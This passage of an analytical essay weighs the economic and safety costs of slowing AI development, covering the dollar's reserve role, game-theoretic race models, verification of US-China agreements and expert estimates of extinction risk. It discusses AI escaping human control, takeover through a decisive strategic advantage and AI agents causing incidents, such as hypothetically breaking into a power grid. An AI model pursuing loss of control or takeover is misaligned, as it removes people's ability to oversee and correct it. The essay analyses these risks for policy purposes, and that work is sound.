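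Holders of dollars might be less patient than holders of sterling were. Eichengreen points out that many sterling holders were colonies or loyal members of the Commonwealth, and that in 1968 Britain guaranteed the dollar value of official sterling reserves to keep them from selling. He doubts that the United States would offer anything similar. Central banks may all prefer a stable dollar, but each would like to sell before the others do. Arvind Krishnamurthy, a finance professor at Stanford, is less worried about a rush to sell. He says losing reserve status is "not like a bank run", because investors need another currency to move to and no credible one exists yet (Murray, 2026).

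### What reserve status is worth to the United States

Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency to make payments abroad and steady their own currencies. They and private investors accept a lower return on dollar assets because those assets are safe and easy to sell. In *Dollar Erosion* (2026), Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that the return is 2 percentage points a year lower. Foreigners hold safe dollar assets worth about 52% of US GDP, so the benefit to the United States is 52% × 2%, or 1.04% of GDP a year. In 2026 that is about $330 billion.

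The benefit's value as a lasting asset is the annual benefit divided by the gap between the discount rate and the economy's growth rate. That gap is 1.73% in historical data, which makes the asset worth 60% of GDP, or $18 trillion. It is 0.97% in current market forecasts, which raises the value to 107% of GDP, or $33 trillion. The totals differ only because the first discounts the future more heavily. Both value the same annual income, so a comparison should use either the annual figure or a total, not their sum.

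Their model also covers partial losses. The results below start from conditions in 2016, and interest rates are after inflation.

| Scenario | Interest rate on government debt | Yearly benefit from foreign holders, share of GDP | Fall in the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 conditions | 0.53% | 1.05% | none |
| Public debt rises to its projected 2036 level | 1.35% | 0.85% | 1.7% |
| The same, and foreigners' preference for dollar assets drops by three-quarters | 1.64% | 0.35% | 6.0% |
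| Foreign demand disappears, with debt at its 2016 level | 1.40% | 0 | 8.8% |

Growing debt raises interest rates almost as much as a complete loss of reserve status would, but it costs the country only 0.2% of GDP a year in lost benefits from foreigners. After a complete loss, the Treasury would eventually pay around $280 billion a year more on its present debt. That would strain the budget, but the nation as a whole would lose less than that amount because much of the money would go to American savers who had replaced the foreign lenders. McCombs School of Business' *History Offers Warning on Dollar and Deficits* suggests that the government might then have to run surpluses, as Holland and Britain did.

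NBER's *Valuing the Dollar's Reserve Currency Status* (2026) gives a fairly stable estimate for interest rates, but its estimate of the dollar's fall ranges from 5.1% to at least 17% depending on assumptions about trade. The model compares two settled economies, so it leaves out any panic during the transition between them.

The dollar's share of reserves has fallen from nearly 75% to below 60% over the past quarter-century, according to Chatham House. It was 56.70% at the end of June 2026, down from 57.18% three months earlier, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?*. Central banks held about $7.5 trillion in dollars, almost exactly as much as before, but they had bought more euros. The euro's share was 20.60% and the Chinese renminbi's was 2.11%. Exchange rates can change these shares even when nobody buys or sells. *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in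 Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) found that a drop in 2025 largely disappeared after adjusting for exchange rates.

Reserve figures also cover a shrinking share of governments' dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) argues that governments have been moving dollars into state banks and pension funds, which those figures leave out. Foreign holdings of Treasury bonds ended 2025 at $9.2 trillion, a year-end record, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation*.

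Changes in the prices of Treasury bonds and the dollar are more worrying than changes in foreign holdings. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the return investors give up to hold ten-year Treasury bonds has dropped from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.2 since 2023. Foreigners own more of these bonds than before, but their share of US public debt has fallen from about 45% in the mid-2010s to 30%, because the government has issued so many. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the dollar lost 6.5% against the euro in three weeks, whereas in earlier panics investors had rushed into dollars.

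AI could help the dollar by making the American economy larger and its debt easier to service. It would do less about tariffs or reckless budgets, and Eichengreen thinks the dollar's position depends above all on America's own policies. Sterling took decades to lose its reserve status, and a one-year delay in AI is short by comparison. If the delay brought forward a complete loss of the dollar's reserve status by one year, it would cost about 1% of GDP. If it raised the chance of a permanent loss by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $180 billion to $330 billion. These figures overlap with the cost of a debt crisis, because such a crisis could end the dollar's reserve role.

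### Becoming poorer and falling behind

A country declines in absolute terms when its people become poorer, and in relative terms when other countries grow faster, even if its own people are getting richer. Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output and grows by 1% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After 20 years, world output has risen by about two-thirds and the country is 22% richer, but its share of world output has dropped to 18%.

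Greece suffered both an absolute loss and a relative decline. In 2024 its income per head was still about 10% below its old peak. Over the same years the European Union average rose from about $47,000 to nearly $55,000, so Greece went from 11% below that average to 31% below it. Part of the widening gap came from the fall in Greek incomes. The rest came from other Europeans getting richer, which did not directly reduce Greek incomes.

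Relative decline can still hurt people at home. Exporters may lose customers to better foreign firms, and their workers may never find jobs that pay as well. A weaker currency makes imports more expensive. Richer foreigners can outbid a country for oil and other scarce goods, or attract its best scientists. The country's currency may lose its reserve status, which would reduce the country's political and military influence. But richer foreigners also buy more exports and invent things that everyone can use.

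Other countries gain much of what a declining country loses. In one version of Jiang and colleagues' model, the end of the dollar's special role lowers American consumption by about 1% and raises foreign consumption by about 1%. An American president has good reason to care about that, but the gains and losses in income roughly cancel out for the world. This calculation leaves out the convenience that foreigners got from holding dollars. A depression, by contrast, lowers the world's total output, because people who are out of work produce nothing. A comparison that counts everyone's interests should therefore include output lost in a debt crisis but leave out most of the $18 trillion to $33 trillion value of the dollar's special role.

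### Whether the income goes to the first country to build AI

A country that adopts AI early gets higher productivity early, whether or not a rival already has it. The extra benefit of being first is mainly the profit from selling a product that nobody else can match, which lasts until competitors catch up.

Suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth and a rival starts six months after the leader. The leader's economy then gains about 0.5% relative to the rival's, compared with both starting together. If the rival started sooner, the leader's citizens would be poorer only through lost sales. As an invented example, suppose foreign customers spend $500 billion a year on the leader's AI and 30% of that is profit. Six months without competition would then be worth $75 billion, or about 0.2% of US GDP. With sales ten times as large, the profit would be about 2% of GDP, so the lead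 could matter a great deal if AI took over a large part of the world's work.

An Oxford academic argues in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that no country can win the AI race, because others will quickly copy and improve on any advance. The claim is asserted rather than measured, but it fits the history of industry. Industrialising first made Britain rich for a long time, and it accounted for about 30% of world trade in the later 19th century, but other countries learned to build the same machines and some overtook it.

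A lead in AI may be harder to close if AI speeds up research on its own successors. In September 2026 Mohamed El-Erian, a Wharton economist, recounted a conversation in which James Manyika of Google called AI an "invention machine for inventions". A rival that copies last year's model could then fall further behind each year, and a six-month lead might be worth far more than estimated above. But El-Erian also cites a Google study which found that AI has spread broadly but not deeply into firms' daily work, leaving much of its productivity potential unused. A country can therefore still gain income from existing models while others build the next one.

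### How the AI boom could itself cause a crisis

AI may eventually remedy economic weakness, as people who argue for speed usually claim, but companies have to pay for data centres and chips years before most of the benefits arrive. El-Erian warns that their borrowing has already helped to push up interest rates, including mortgage rates. Some of the usual foreign buyers of American securities have also become less willing to buy them. In some regions, data centres have raised electricity prices. He is excited about AI in the long run and thinks it could ease the problem of high debt, but he thinks the boom may make that problem worse first. He doesn't estimate how much of the recent rise in rates comes from AI, and government deficits are an obvious alternative cause.

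The Oxford academic goes further and expects a crash, writing of "when, not if, the bubble bursts". The academic puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, financed by growing debt and inflated share prices. If half of that investment proved worthless, the direct loss would be $1.2 trillion, or nearly 4% of US GDP, though investors in other countries would bear part of it. The effect on jobs would depend heavily on who had lent the money. People spend less when their shares fall, but when borrowers default, banks and funds may also cut lending to sound businesses.

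The revenue growth of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is only limited evidence that investment in AI will pay off. Nvidia earns its money from the companies building data centres, so its sales reflect how much those companies are spending, not whether their own customers will pay enough to cover it. Optimists still point to the money that AI is already bringing in, and El-Erian himself writes that Nvidia's revenue growth continues to validate the scale of investment. What firms and households pay for AI services would be a better test.

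Another defence of the boom is that the gains could be large even on pessimistic assumptions. The Oxford academic thinks that AI will do little for care, construction or hospitality, and expects the main gains in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20% of the US economy. Doubling productivity there would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Spread over ten years, though, that would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the recent US rate. Investors could still lose money if they had paid prices that only larger gains would justify, or if competition forced companies to pass most of the gains on to customers.

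A slowdown could make a crash more or less likely. Many data centres make financial sense only if stronger models arrive on time, so a sudden halt might leave their owners unable to repay loans. Continuing at full speed lets those debts grow, so a later disappointment would do more harm. A delay that companies and lenders knew about in advance would be safer than an abrupt one, because they could postpone construction and loans before committing money. Companies could also keep existing data centres busy by selling current models to more customers.

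## Estimate the cost of falling behind a rival country

A country that comes second in AI may lose exports and some of its best scientists, but advocates of racing mostly fear that the winner could dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out their argument in detail before criticizing it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of thinking. According to the argument, whoever controlled AGI could automate most work, including research, and so pull ahead in wealth and technology. Military superiority would follow, and perhaps a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take complete control of the world.

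The argument assumes that AGI will be feasible soon, that controlling it first would give a decisive advantage, that a nation's safety and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or likely to start. If AGI gave no decisive advantage, the loser could catch up later, and coming second would be much less frightening.

These ideas have influenced American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and the White House's 2025 AI plan called winning the race imperative. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay was reportedly read in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

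### Lasting authoritarian rule

The worst outcome in this argument is that an authoritarian state wins and then rules the world permanently. Past dictatorships have fallen because foreign powers defeated them, or because soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders. No foreign power could defeat a state with a decisive advantage, and AI systems could replace many of its soldiers and officials. Permanent rule of this kind counts as an existential loss, so a slowdown may reduce the risk of extinction while increasing another existential risk.

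A victory by one's own country could also lead to tyranny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the catastrophic risks of AI the possibility that a small group, or even one person, gains control of AGI and uses it to seize power. The relevant figure is therefore how much more likely tyranny is if the rival wins. An American who sees a 35% chance of permanent tyranny if China wins and a 5% chance if the United States wins should count 30 percentage points in favour of winning, not 35.

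People will also disagree about how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may consider it far less bad, because its subjects would survive and many might have tolerable lives, while someone who cares mainly about the distant future may consider it nearly as bad if the regime prevented most of what humanity could have achieved. It is also very hard to know whether any regime would last forever.

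### How long a rival would need to catch up

The United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites. That description could fit a lead of a few months or of a year, so it is worth trying several figures. If both countries' speeds are constant, the arithmetic is simple:

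**Time to catch up = lead ÷ (rival's pace − leader's pace)**

The leader's normal pace counts as 1, and a lead of six months is the distance that the leader normally covers in six months.

| Lead | Leader halts, rival at full pace | Leader halts, rival at three-quarters pace | Leader at half pace, rival at full pace | Leader at half pace, rival at three-quarters pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
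| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months | 48 months |

With a six-month lead, the United States could halt AI development for six months, or work at half pace for a year, before a rival at full pace caught up. If it also held the rival to three-quarters pace, it could work at half pace for two years. Chip restrictions are the main way to slow the rival. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much that will slow Chinese laboratories.

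A rival's pace may also depend on the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a follower can train its own models on the answers of better models, a method called distillation. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy and might slow down as it caught up.

Spies could close the gap much faster by stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a powerful state's highest-priority operations. A laboratory that raced to gain three more months could lose its whole lead in one theft. If it instead slowed down and used some of that time to improve security, its lead might be more secure, even if shorter.

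### When racing is worth the added risk

The case for racing can now be put as a test. A slowdown makes a rival more likely to win, and racing makes extinction more likely, so racing pays only if:

**Extinction risk added by racing < rise in the rival's chance of winning under a slowdown × loss from the rival's win as a share of the loss from extinction**

Suppose racing adds 5 percentage points to extinction risk, and slowing down adds 20 points to the rival's chance of winning. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival's win would be more than a quarter as bad as extinction, because 5 / 20 = 0.25. If racing adds only 1 point to extinction risk, the rival's win would have to be more than one-twentieth as bad. If racing adds 20 points, the rival's win would have to be worse than extinction.

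Political leaders may not compare changes in risk, as this test does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

A rival's AI could also cause extinction, so the estimate has to include that risk. All the numbers here and in the table are invented, and they assume that only the winner's AI can cause extinction. Suppose a leader that races has an 80% chance of winning, and its AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone. If it slows down, those chances fall to 60% and 10%. The table shows how the comparison between racing and slowing down depends on the rival.

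| What the rival does | Extinction risk if the leader races | Extinction risk if the leader slows | Rival wins and people survive, if the leader races | Rival wins and people survive, if the leader slows | How bad a rival's win must be for racing to pay (extinction = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races, and its AI has a 15% extinction risk | 15% | 12% | 17% | 34% | More than 18% |
| Races, and its AI has a 30% extinction risk | 18% | 18% | 14% | 28% | Any loss at all |
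| Slows if the leader does, which cuts its risk from 15% to 10% and its chance of winning from 40% to 30% | 15% | 10% | 17% | 27% | More than 50% |

In the top row, slowing down makes the leader's own AI 5 points safer but reduces total extinction risk by only 3 points, because the more dangerous rival wins more often. If the rival is twice as reckless as the leader is when racing, slowing down doesn't reduce extinction risk. If the rival slows down too, extinction risk falls by the full 5 points and the rival gains less ground.

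Suppose a rival's win would raise the chance of permanent tyranny by about 33 percentage points compared with a win at home, and that such tyranny is half as bad as extinction. A rival's win is then about 17% as bad as extinction, leaving out smaller losses such as lost exports. This makes a slowdown very slightly better in the top row, racing clearly better in the middle row, and a slowdown clearly better in the bottom row. People who agree about the value of freedom and survival can therefore disagree about racing because they expect different things of the rival.

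### How competitors choose between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its progress is its skill level minus its safety level. The team that makes the most progress wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

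A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe.

When two teams know each other's skill, the more skilled one can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team would cut its own safety to just below 0.2 and win, since a small chance of a safe victory is better than a certain loss. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

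In this model, a larger lead makes the world safer, which supports the case for keeping the United States well ahead, but only because the leader uses its lead to work on safety. A leader that uses up its lead on an early pause will have less of it left later, when AI systems are more dangerous. Enmity also matters as much as the lead does in the model, so a policy that widened the lead but made the rival more afraid of losing could leave both countries less safe.

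More teams can increase the danger too, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Better information can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up, while a team that doesn't know its position can only guess. This is a problem for agreements that let rivals inspect each other's progress.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies, in which the number of competitors is also central. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a company below a critical market size and a negative one above it,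 but companies keep racing even when it is negative.

Dziuda explains this odd result in UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The model may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation, yet still invest billions in it. A rule that binds everyone can make each company better off, even if none would slow down alone.

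The same model has mixed implications for restricting chips. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies they can also reduce the risk, because each company can do more safety work. When there are many companies, extra resources increase the risk. If governments behave like the companies in the model, cutting off a rival's chips in a contest between two countries would delay the rival's AI but might make it more dangerous. Treating governments like companies is a large assumption, because governments worry about invasion and domestic politics as well as profit.

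Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, the others should slow down as well. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. In their model, restraint by one competitor makes speed less urgent for the rest, as long as they believe the commitment. President Trump, by contrast, fears that China would use any American restraint to get ahead.

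### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives the most pessimistic account. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a misaligned AGI ruins both. Tan argues that the players wouldn't stop however bad the catastrophe would be, because each suffers the same ruin whether it or its rival deploys the AI.

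Suppose the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1, each player loses 100 in the event of ruin, and there is an 80% chance that the AGI is safe. The player that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. The other gets no prize but shares the risk, so it can expect −20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each of them 0, but each would rather be first than second. If each would lose 1,000 instead, the figures are −193 and −200. The advantage of going first is still 7, because both players face the same expected loss from ruin.

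Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which players race even though they expect to lose by it. In this example, players race once the prize exceeds 1.25, but deployment isn't worthwhile in itself until the prize exceeds 26.25. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 251.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region.

The cancellation assumes that someone deploys now, with the same 80% chance of safety whoever it is. The result changes if each player would wait when the other does, and further research raises the chance of safety to 90% before either deploys. A player that then comes second can expect −10, which is better than −13 for deploying first today. With ruin at 1,000, the figures are −100 and −193, so a larger catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting in this scenario. Tan's result therefore applies to the last stage of a race against a rival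 that won't stop, and is much less relevant to rivals who would use extra time well.

The problem gets worse when a player trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. If it thinks its own has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects −13 from going first and −30 from going second. This raises its motive to hurry from 7 to 17, and the extra 10 comes entirely from wanting to prevent a disaster. The same reasoning applies in the middle row of the earlier table, where the rival was more reckless. One side may be right that its rival's AGI is less safe, but if both sides believe this about each other, they both race and at least one of them is wrong.

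Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters will not end the race unless they lead to new rules that change the payoffs. The events of 2026 fit this prediction only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after incidents with their agents, without any binding agreement. But the pauses were short, the companies continued most of their commercial work, and governments did not stop competing.

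### Whether two rivals could stop together

Much of the argument about racing depends on whether each country would race even if it knew the other would not. If so, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a high enough risk of doom turns the contest into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

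To find the point where the game changes, suppose the rival has paused. A country that builds superintelligence alone gains the value of winning if its AI is safe and suffers the loss from doom if it isn't. If nobody builds, nothing changes. The country should therefore pause as well if the probability of doom is above:

**Value of winning ÷ (value of winning + loss from doom)**

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. The severity of losing still matters, because it determines how much a country will suffer if it wrongly trusts its rival to pause.

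A reader of the essay pointed out that leaders may value winning very highly, for example because advanced AI might save them from ageing and death. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The essay also compares building superintelligence with never building it, but a pause of a year or two gives up much less. Such a pause should therefore be easier to accept than the formula suggests, provided each side can check that the other has stopped.

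Tan acknowledges a 2025 model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model, the players choose before a race begins. Tan's result and RAND's are compatible, and together they suggest an agreement will be harder to reach once deployment is close.

### The case against racing

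Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. For most of their argument, they accept that AGI is near and would give its owner a decisive advantage. They list several ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. People might lose control of AI, or a small group might misuse it. A country might start a war to stop its rival from finishing first. Rapid disruption might cause one social system after another to fail, and competition might push people to gradually hand over power to machines. Technical alignment work addresses only the loss of control, and a race leaves less time to deal with the other risks.

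Nuclear weapons make a race even more dangerous. Today a nuclear power hesitates to attack another because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back. If AI could locate hidden missiles and submarines, a first strike might seem feasible. A government that believed a rival had this ability, even mistakenly, could decide to keep its own weapons ready to launch at the first sign of an attack.

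Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with an example in which a race doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less by the time dangerous models arrive. Many safety methods also work only if someone can act on the results, so a company that feels unable to stop gains little from a test showing that its model is dangerous.

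They also doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rival. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To get far enough ahead, a country would have to prevent theft, sabotage and perhaps missile strikes on its data centres.

Their opponents can reply that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. The philosophers answer that such rapid progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage to use. That risk lowers the value of winning, but a rival that won and kept control of its AI would be just as frightening.

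They give each outcome a score to show how these points change the decision. The scores mainly rank the outcomes, and their exact values mean little.

| Outcome for one country | Score if advocates of racing are right | Score after the authors' objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the other doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The other races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

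In the middle column, racing always scores higher. In the right-hand column, a country should hold back if its rival does (5 versus 3) but race if its rival races (1 versus 0). The objections therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the authors chose the scores to express their argument, so the table is not independent evidence for it. The score of 5 also rests on the assumption that cooperation would work well.

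The most serious reply is that the rival may race regardless of what the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this isn't certain, because racing persuades rivals that they must race too, and a country that holds back can still negotiate with them. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights.

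That evidence looks weaker now that an American president openly describes the contest as a race he must not lose. But there is better evidence that politicians talk about racing than that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did. The philosophers make a strong case against a country speeding up first, but a much weaker one against a country refusing to stop alone. The racing test gives a similar result, as its answer changed most when the rival's behaviour changed.

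In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that countries instead deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. This might give countries more time without requiring much trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but worry that if cyberattacks stop working, the remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data centre, possibly one that a government had wrongly identified. The protection would also be temporary, because better algorithms will eventually let developers train powerful models without such large data centres.

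### What an agreement would need

Under an agreement to slow down, each country would need a way to check what the other is doing. Frontier training currently takes large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy to find and monitor. Inspectors could record how much computation a data centre performs, and independent auditors could test new models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that inspections might reveal commercial or military secrets, so researchers are looking for methods that reveal little beyond whether a country is complying. Better algorithms could also make small secret projects more capable.

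Inspectors need to catch a breach before it gives the cheating country a decisive lead. If secret training would take six months to produce such a lead and inspectors would notice after two, the other country would have four months to respond. The response also has to hurt enough to discourage cheating. Economic sanctions are an obvious option, but they may do little to deter a government that expects to dominate the world.

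Tan thinks good monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a leader could see that its rival was far behind. Near the end, monitoring could increase that pressure, because a country that learned its rival was about to deploy AGI might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser part of the winner's gains. In the earlier example, with ruin at 100, the loser's share would have to be about 49% to remove the incentive to deploy too soon. Governments seem unlikely to promise that much, or to believe a rival that did, but a smaller share would still help somewhat.

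The United States and China have agreed on far less than this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' statements, which differ little except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

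The channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents require a warning, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

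Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Earlier in the month, Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could make a later agreement easier to check, but they wouldn't show either government how fast the other was developing AI.

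The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire suspects that September's modest results were close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is also tightening its restrictions on chips, which China opposes. If the United States slowed down in the next year, it would therefore have to rely on its existing lead and those restrictions, with no way to verify that China had slowed down too.

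## Estimate how much of the extinction risk depends on speed

The test for racing depends on how much extinction risk a faster pace adds, and so far that number has been invented. Surveys mostly collect estimates of the total risk from AI, but someone who puts the total at 50% and thinks delay would change nothing has no safety reason to slow down. The total is still an upper limit on how much risk a slowdown could remove.

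### Estimates of the total

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,052 replied. The median answer was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median was up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before this year's models and incidents.

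Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to rely on.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in *FAQ*. The invitations did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Worried researchers therefore probably did not skew the result by answering in greater numbers. It is still doubtful that AI researchers can forecast extinction at all, and Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

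Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

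AI Impacts also asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The same group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10%. Many researchers evidently see a serious danger but either don't believe that slowing down would reduce it or think the benefits of speed justify the risk.

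The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* addresses speed more directly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

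The two scenarios behind the eight-point gap may be many years of progress apart, so the gap does not measure the effect of a one-year delay. If they were ten years apart, each year would account for 0.8 points on average. Some of the gap may also reflect what forecasters would learn about AI rather than harm done by the pace, because rapid progress by 2030 would be a sign that very powerful AI is possible this century. Forecasters on both sides did agree that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

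Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, have tended to estimate a much lower risk of extinction from AI than AI specialists have. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist with 3%. The discussions did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

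At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes this figure from the project's worked example and contrasts it with a 25% estimate by Samotsvety, another forecasting group, that misaligned AI will take over by 2100.

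| Who estimated it | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No fixed date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
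| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control over AI | During an 18-month full-speed takeoff | 75% |

Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters were answering different questions. People could survive a loss of control, and a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave seven billion alive. The 75% estimate also applies only if AI reaches a full-speed takeoff. A forecaster who accepted that estimate but gave such a takeoff a 10% chance would put the risk of catastrophe by that route at 7.5%.

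The rest is real disagreement about whether companies can control much more capable systems and how the world would respond. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed 10% of humanity. A low estimate of this kind may already assume that governments will restrain AI, so it isn't proof that restraint is unnecessary.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

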